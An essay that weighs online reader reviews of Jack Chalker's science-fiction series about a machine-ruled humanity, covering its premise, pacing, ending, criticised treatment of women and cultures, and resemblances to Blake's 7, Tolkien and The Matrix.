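The written reviews have a similar problem, because at least eight of the thirty at the top of Goodreads' page for the first novel are by people returning to it, and people mostly return to books they liked. In June 2018, one of them reasoned that any book still on their shelf after thirty years must have been enjoyable the first time, then gave this one three stars and suspected they would have given it more when they were younger. The reviews also aren't all independent. Several people reviewed more than one volume, and a reviewer called E.W. posted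 the same paragraph of praise under three volumes.

The reviews can't show what share of readers liked the series. They are better evidence of particular faults, especially those that both admirers and detractors report.

### Premise, characters and ending

Readers most often praise the premise. A reviewer in August 2019 read the novel as partly about the danger of accepting an imposed culture and identity without question, which describes life on the reservations well. Another reader said in October 2021 that they had never seen anything like its mixture of Native American historical fiction and rule by machine.

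Reviewers disagree about the pace. One, in October 2025, loved the opening but found that the book never slowed down, and that three new characters arrived as soon as the existing ones felt familiar. Another, in January 2023, called it slow until near the end. Both reactions are believable, since the novel has two separate chases but also has to explain an entire society before either chase makes sense.

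Many of the complaints are about the explanations. A reader in October 2017 disliked how often one character lectures another, and one in December 2018 found the characters one-dimensional and given to speeches about their own motives. A third, in September 2023, objected to a passage in the prison where the narrator reports that Hawks has won the respect of the prisoners' leader by wrestling him and beating him once or twice. The reader did not believe that Hawks, a historian, could do this, and would have liked to see the fight.

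Even some readers who like the books find the characters flat. Phil gave the first book four stars but called it more plot than character driven, and Harold Ogle, who enjoyed the second, found the characters' voices interchangeable, as in much science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s. A few disagree, including a LibraryThing reviewer who found each character unique, "with depth and flaws and quirks".

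The ending disappointed several readers. On the Goodreads page for *Masks of the Martyrs*, the last book in the series, Gavin called the showdown anticlimactic in May 2015 and gave the book 2.5 stars. Readers in September 2016 and November 2025 wished that Chalker had spread its events over two volumes. Their complaint is supported by the plot, since the fugitives still need three of the five rings when the book begins. In August 2018, a reader who did not find the book rushed still thought the ending was lame. Phil called the ending epic, and someone who had reread the series several times by 2008 still found it satisfying. *Chalker, Jack*, an undated page of one reader's verdicts at Doug's Library, describes the series as fairly good but contrived and recommends many other authors ahead of Chalker.

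### The treatment of women

The most serious objection is to the novel's sexual violence and its treatment of female characters. A Goodreads reviewer in September 2023 accepted that fiction can deal with rape, but found it throughout this novel, sometimes with under-age victims, and thought that parts leaned towards fetish. The reviewer also pointed out that Chalker introduces Song Ching as the kind of woman men fantasise about and gives her age as seventeen by the end of the same paragraph.

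In a February 2024 review, Storm Bookwyrm also criticized the forced alteration of female characters. By the end of the first novel, Hawks's two wives, the twin sisters and Song Ching have all had their bodies changed to make them more sexually attractive and their minds changed to make them devoted to children. The reviewer concluded that Chalker was indulging his own tastes and that his dry, clinical prose disguised this.

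Several reviewers attributed all this to the book's age, and one doubted in 2018 that a publisher would still accept it. But some readers had already objected in the 1980s. On Usenet in January 1988, Michael Farren complained of Chalker's "sub-adolescent hangups" and the exaggerated bodies he gave to transformed characters. Posters in that decade mostly mocked Chalker for repeating himself, though, and paid less attention to the harm done to the women.

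Harold Ogle's April 2021 review of the second novel offers the best defence of Chalker. Ogle considers two explanations for the women who have been altered to seek pregnancy constantly. Chalker may have been so misogynistic that he wanted his female characters out of the action, or he may have meant the alterations as body horror, like the permanent loss of one's own shape. Ogle leans towards body horror because the book does not linger on sex, but he finds the result gross either way. He also wishes Chalker had made more use of the tracker Manka Warlock, who is educated, fierce and competent.

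Ogle and Storm Bookwyrm both notice the clinical tone but draw opposite conclusions from it, so the plot is better evidence than the tone. An intent to horrify explains Song Ching's story well, because she suffers the fate she fled and the reader knows what she loses. It doesn't explain why the same thing happens to the other women in the group, or why nothing comparable happens to the men. Hawks also has his mind rewritten, but nobody redesigns him for breeding. In Storm Bookwyrm's account of the second novel, the fugitives hardly treat the women's conditioning as a problem and are polite to the scientist responsible for much of the harm. Compulsive pregnancy also appears in three of Chalker's other works, according to the checklist. Chalker may well have intended some horror, but he seems to have chosen its victims according to his own preoccupations.

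Other readers praise the novel for its range of characters. The October 2021 reviewer admired how Chalker included polygamy, same-sex relationships, a character who changes sex and capable people of many races without drawing attention to any of it. In September 2016, a reader of the last volume said that a cast so varied in race, gender and sexuality was very rare. Storm Bookwyrm also grants that the women are often more capable than the men. The book deserves credit for this as a 1986 paperback adventure, but the objection is about what happens to these women, not their abilities. In February 2020, a mother who loves the series was reading it aloud to June, presumably her child, and leaving out the "unnecessary evils".

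### Native American and Chinese characters

Readers have criticized the novel's treatment of cultures more mildly. A reviewer in October 2020 thought its idea of a "primitive" people rested on stereotypes, including a romantic picture of indigenous life, but noted that the supposedly simple people are the ones clever enough to threaten Master System. The LibraryThing reviewer who liked the characters also found some stereotyping, but judged it mild for the period given that the leads are a Native American man and a Chinese woman. Hawks's profession still goes against one stereotype, as a hostile reviewer showed in October 2024 by scoffing at the idea of an educated Native American.

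Master System built the reservations and implanted their traditions, so the romanticised Plains nation could reflect the machine's stereotype rather than Chalker's. These readers do not raise this defence. It would work best if the characters noticed how the copy differs from the real history. Hawks, a historian, is well placed to notice, but no reader reports that he does. The defence is also weak for the name China Nightingale. The September 2023 reviewer was not convinced that the computers knew no Mandarin, a reasonable doubt given that the same machines run a restored Han China.

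### Likenesses and influence

In July 2009, Harold Ogle found every main step of the first novel's plot in the first two episodes of *Blake's 7*, a BBC television series that ran from 1978 to 1981. In those episodes, a population is kept in ignorance, a hero learns a secret and is deported, and a group of prisoners with useful skills takes over a ship with a thinking computer. Ogle burst out laughing near the end of the novel when he realised why it seemed familiar. A reader of the second novel made the same comparison in July 2018 and wondered whether the similarity was a coincidence.

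Neither reader offers evidence that Chalker had seen the programme, though the dates allow for influence and he had many chances to hear about it at the World Science Fiction Conventions, nearly all of which he attended from 1965 to 2004. His 1987 bibliography names Raymond Chandler, Conan and *Gilligan's Island* as models for other series but mentions none for this one. The resemblance is close enough to make borrowing plausible, though prison breaks and mismatched crews are common in adventure fiction. Ogle also found that the second novel resembled the programme less.

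The debt to *The Lord of the Rings* is easier to establish, because a reader in 2017 spotted a reference to the "Fellowship of the Ring(s)" in *Pirates of the Thunder*. Chalker evidently knew that readers would compare the two. He reversed the quest, though. His heroes must collect five rings that can defeat their enemy, whereas Tolkien's must destroy one that belongs to theirs. Chalker's own name for the series was The Malebolge Rings, after the circle of Dante's hell that consists of ten concentric ditches, and the echo of Tolkien in the series title is not his work.

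More readers mention *The Matrix* than either of these. In the film, as in the novel, people live in ignorance under the rule of machines, and a machine can load skills into someone's head. The film came out in 1999, thirteen years after the novel, so the novel could have influenced the film but not the reverse. A reader raised that possibility in October 2026 but did not claim to know, and nobody else offers evidence for it. Both works could have drawn on older fiction, such as Philip K. Dick's story "We Can Remember It for You Wholesale" (1966), in which a company sells implanted memories. Unlike the film's prisoners, who live in a simulation, Chalker's live on real plains and in bodies that Master System has physically changed.

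Ogle suggests that the *Star Trek* series of the 1990s may have copied the transmuter for their transporters and replicators, but the transporter had been on television since 1966. Only E.W., who has ten books listed on Goodreads, says that Chalker's series was among the works that shaped their own fiction. None of these critics or readers connects the novel with the debate about the risks of real AI, and they compare Master System only with other fictional computers.
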